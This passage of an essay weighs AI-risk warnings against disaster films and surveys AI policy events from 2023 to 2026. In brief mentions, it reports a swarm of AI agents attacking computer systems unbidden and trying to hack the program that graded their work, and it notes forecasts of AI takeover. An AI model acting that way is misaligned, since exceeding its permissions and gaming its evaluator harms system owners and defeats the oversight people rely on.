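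Viewers' average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 after seeing the film. About 61% gave the same answer both times, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. But viewers also thought it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes, with the average rating falling from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Some had trouble separating the science from the fiction. In discussion groups a month later, one participant said the feelings fade as you get on with daily life. Another said a zombie film had left him wondering for about a month how he would protect his family, but this film had affected him no more than any other.

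A vivid disaster film can raise concern about a danger and also make it seem like science fiction, so a film about AI may not make the risk feel real. Linch feared the second effect when the trailer for *Don't Look Up* reminded him of *The Terminator*.

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had a far larger audience. More than 80 million Americans watched it on ABC in November 1983, and many people expected it to turn the country against the arms race. *Before and after the day after* describes a study that used telephone interviews with random national samples before and after the broadcast, as well as messages to the White House, Congress, the network and antinuclear groups. Views on nuclear war and armaments changed little, and no new movement appeared. The one surprise was that the film helped President Reagan, as people rallied behind him.

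Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. Etienne and colleagues count them among the researchers who attribute much of the film's effect to its publicity rather than to watching it.

Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David and found it greatly depressing. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) suggests that it changed his view of nuclear weapons, and four years after seeing it he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that removed a whole class of missiles. The film doesn't deserve much credit for the treaty, because he had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. Still, the example shows a weakness in all these surveys. A film that influences one president, or a few people who run AI companies, could matter a great deal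 without changing the national averages that surveys measure.

Effects on behaviour seem to wear off. Skeptical Science describes research on *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about global warming. In areas where it was showing, people bought 50% more voluntary carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. A year later, little difference remained. Big Think reports that national opinion changed very little in the two years after the premiere, although many people believed Gore had transformed the debate. Americans who were already concerned became more concerned.

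### Tests of warnings about AI

For AI itself, the closest evidence comes from tests of articles and news clips. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, ran two rounds of these tests. In the first, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, 500 American and Dutch participants each read or watched one item about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had more effect than articles.

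In the second round, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans one of seven items each, with 50 people per item. Depending on the item, the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. The largest rise in the extinction estimate followed a TIME essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down advanced AI development altogether. Two of the seven items came from TIME, but neither was Tegmark's comet essay, which the magazine published that month.

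These results show little more than that people who have just seen a warning give more worried answers. There was no control group, so nobody knows how far the answers would have moved without the warning, and participants who answer the same question before and after it can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. The groups were also small. After *The Economist*'s item, 52% of readers ranked AI higher among the causes of extinction, compared with 48% of viewers after CNN's, a difference of two people. The Observatory did not measure how long the changes lasted.

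The tests also don't isolate the effect of an analogy. To measure that effect, a researcher would have to give everyone the same facts about AI and randomly assign them a version that opens with an asteroid, the Manhattan Project or no comparison. The experiment that described crime as a "beast" or a "virus" had roughly this design and found a modest effect. Estimates of AI risk may be easier to shift, since college graduates in Karger's research changed theirs considerably after seeing the odds of rare events.

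### Attention and persuasion

Films draw attention to their subjects. *The Long Melt* (2015) repeats Leiserowitz's finding that *The Day After Tomorrow* generated more than ten times as much news coverage as the UN climate panel's 2001 report. An article in The Conversation makes a similar case for *Don't Look Up*, arguing that audiences consider a topic more important when the media cover it more.

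The attention a film brings to an issue may not last long. Leiserowitz and a colleague found that visits to websites about global warming were higher from 10 days before the release of *The Day After Tomorrow* until 19 days after it. The same period for *Oppenheimer* would have run from 11 July to 9 August 2023. Roose's account of Anthropic, Nolan's remark about an "Oppenheimer moment" and Karp's essay of that name all appeared between those dates.

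Writers were still using the phrase in 2026, after the window had closed. But counting its appearances would be a poor way to measure persuasion, because the count would combine Karp's and Schallenberg's opposite conclusions with Omaar's denial that the moment had come at all. A rising count would show only that more writers found the phrase useful. A researcher would need to know what readers thought before they encountered it to show that it persuaded anyone.

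The Observatory has at least tracked public opinion before and after the film's release. It asks about 300 Americans at a time to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. Otto, who reports the results, calls the method rough. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

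*Oppenheimer* came out between the second and third surveys, when the share rose by three points. With samples of this size, a change of up to about five points could be due to chance. The earlier five-point rise happened before the film's release, and the Observatory attributes it to news coverage of ChatGPT. The largest rise, of nine points, came after April 2024, when *Oppenheimer* had been out for nine months and *Don't Look Up* for more than two years.

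## 2023–2026: were the warnings about AI ignored?

Leaders and journalists mostly took notice of serious warnings about AI, whereas the comparison with the comet in *Don't Look Up* implies that they would ignore them. By the autumn of 2026 the warnings were widely reported, and the heads of the biggest AI companies were repeating them. Some governments passed laws and some companies made promises, but very little of this slowed the development of more powerful AI.

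### From a one-sentence statement to state laws

On 30 May 2023, five weeks after Tegmark's essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran three of the leading AI companies. In *Don't Look Up*, the people who stand to profit from the comet never give the astronomers that kind of support.

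Governments reacted within months. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. In November, Britain held the first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks within set limits.

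The American government then changed direction. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and Trump's officials were soon promising a second Manhattan Project. The comparison to Don't Look Up fits these months best, though the officials seem to have been motivated more by a belief that losing to China was the bigger danger than by distraction.

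American states went further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws require companies to disclose more about the risks they take, but do not limit how quickly they may build more capable models.

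In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei uses a different story to explain why politics moves so slowly. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Two hobbits try to rouse him to defend his forest but can hardly make him hurry. Treebeard fits much of this record better than President Orlean in *Don't Look Up* does, because he is slow but no donor has bought him. Yet governments can move quickly when they want to. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in the same month the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's.

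### One resignation

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,386 signatures by September. It said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, added a comment urging people to build the tools for a slowdown before they need them.

It took a junior researcher to put AI safety "in the spotlight", according to TIME's *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic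 replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Other Anthropic employees also publicly agreed with Coxon (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*).

When Dibiasky warns a television audience in *Don't Look Up*, the hosts try to keep things light. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The same day TIME published Bengio's *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), which described recent cybersecurity incidents as a preview of losing control of AI. In *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, the veteran climate reporter Revkin (2026) told readers they needed to dig into the subject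 whether their main concern was climate change or politics.

Some journalists wanted proposals for action as well as warnings. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not said what people should do. Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, thought the better question was why action was taking so long, and wanted more oversight of AI companies. Reviewers of *Don't Look Up* had noticed the same lack of a plan in early 2022, pointing out that AI had no equivalent of the film's cancelled rocket mission to deflect the comet.

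The science writer Philip Ball was puzzled that Coxon had such an impact, because the claims were old. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, Ball lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's regular prophecies, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He suggests Coxon's posts may have been the last straw for people already uneasy about the speed of AI and its effects on their lives.

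Polls from that autumn support him. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October, found that 64% of American adults thought so, including majorities of both parties, and that only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, one of five surveys compared by Our World in Data (2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The public in the film splits into hostile camps over the comet, but these polls show no division that sharp.

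These figures measure how people answer when asked about the subject. In the Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted survey, only 24% of Americans named AI. People can sincerely tell a pollster that AI might threaten human survival and still vote based on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

### The companies ask for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months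 a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent it.
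3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also defended having ignored the most famous earlier request, the 2023 call by Tegmark's institute for a pause. He wrote that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. He argued that the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

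Amodei's argument is a serious answer to the charge that people simply refused to look. If he is right, some of the inaction of 2023 was reasonable. But his argument covers only the technical research. Governments did not need powerful models to work out how to verify a slowdown. They could have spent those three years doing so, but in July 2026 the employees were still asking them to start.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, CEO of the chip company Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier, according to Parekh.

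Washington was less receptive to the warnings. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The Associated Press reported that the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence", in a story PBS News published as *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

The government did take limited action two weeks later, on 29 September, when companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The accord's commitments are voluntary, but they go further than anything Trump had asked for before. On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams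 and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Officials meanwhile grew tired of hearing about doom. Curi (2026) interviewed lawmakers and White House advisers for *Washington's message to AI execs* and found that even supporters of AI wished its founders would stop talking and build their products safely. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno complained in a letter to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

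The sentiment resembles President Orlean's in *Don't Look Up*, but officials also had a better reason to be annoyed. Amodei had attended the September gathering with Trump without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials about them on 8 October and published the news the next evening. One official called this "hiding the ball". Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete.

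### What a six-week delay buys

The companies spoke up again on 30 November. Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also let the government block dangerous training or releases. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. VandeHei and Allen (2026) summed all this up in the headline *AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!*

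Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety work. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days.

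Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls six weeks a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Comparing the delay with that gap is a fair way to judge how much it might hurt Anthropic, but gives little indication of how much later dangerous AI will arrive.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, used a model to estimate that the training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues while the big training run is on hold. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

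| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
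| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to one model after another. Researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this reduces the effect. All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

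In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, even the 60-day wait would provide only about four months of extra time, and the training delay less than 1% of a year. But the estimates leave out whatever the extra safety staff accomplish in the meantime, which was the delay's stated purpose. Amodei has also said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

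For people who wanted a halt, this was far too little. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and objected, "You need to stop the car!" After the second essay, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Tegmark had ended his essay with a similar image of a cliff.

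Lifland supported most of Amodei's proposed law but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano had also called for a pause in November and thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. If Christiano is even roughly right about the timing, annual audits that begin in 2028 will come too late.

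### Isherwell and the heads of AI companies

Peter Isherwell, the billionaire in *Don't Look Up*, plays down the danger of the comet and lets no outside scientist review his plan. By contrast, Amodei calls the risks of AI serious, has invited outside evaluators into his company and has asked for a law that would let the government block his own models. Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control, but they and Amodei are still building AI.

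Coxon knew people would ask why the builders keep going if they truly believe this. Amodei has given several reasons. He rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and argues that careful choices can make the risks very small. He says stopping would mean giving up cures for diseases, and a cure for his own father's disease came a few years too late. Stopping might also, he argues, let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that a careful company in the lead can push its competitors to adopt better practices, because recruits and customers reward such practices. He believes AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

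The claim about leading the race is the weak point. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In November, METR, a non-profit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. His assurance that Anthropic would stop also depends on the company's own judgement. The Straits Times' *‘They're playing with our lives’* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks.

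Like Isherwell, Amodei has faith in his own company's methods and hopes to end disease and poverty, but he does not share Isherwell's denial. The astronomer Mindy is closer to him in one way, because Mindy tries to do some good from inside the government and ends up reassuring the public. Coxon accuses many AI executives and senior researchers of something similar, saying that they choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. But Mindy did not create the comet, and nobody in McKay's film both issues the warning and creates the danger, as Oppenheimer does in Nolan's.

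Someone who expects the head of an AI company to act like Isherwell, the tech CEO in *Don't Look Up*, will look for denial. They may relax when a company head speaks frankly about extinction, even though frankness doesn't make the product any safer.

### Who gains from the warnings

Ball thinks the press listened to Coxon too much, which is nearly the reverse of the complaint in the comet comparison. He and the journalist Natasha Lennard are among the critics who argue that talk of doom serves the industry or hides the harm AI is already doing. Ball was dismayed by how little journalists questioned the warnings, and saw Derbyshire's stunned reply to Hinton as the result of years of grooming. In his account, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and it flatters them to have an invention that might end the world.

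Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth, so he does not need to accuse anyone of lying. That makes his argument stronger than the common claim that the warnings are marketing. Coxon denied that claim, and it fits badly with people having given up their jobs to speak. Ball's argument explains why audiences trust insiders so readily, but it can't show that the insiders are wrong. By September, some of the evidence no longer depended on their reputations, because METR had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents and its findings were public.

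The companies' financial interests are another reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. It did so on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest such sale on record. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the training delay. One day's price doesn't show why investors bought, but caution clearly did not deter them. Karpf opposed letting the industry police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation and did not want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

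Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen report. The term describes an industry that bends regulation to its own advantage, usually against smaller competitors. The charge has some merit. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and an agreement that preserves every company's position suits the leader. A bill that Anthropic proposed in October would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Curi, although one of the company's policy officials later retreated from parts of it. But a compulsory waiting period would most restrict whichever company had the best model, and would barely affect a start-up with no frontier model.

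In September Sacks had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. A company can slow down alone without permission, as Anthropic did in November. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved. Without such an agreement, each company can slow down only as much as it can manage while its rivals carry on. Anthropic offered six weeks, which Lifland estimates will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days.
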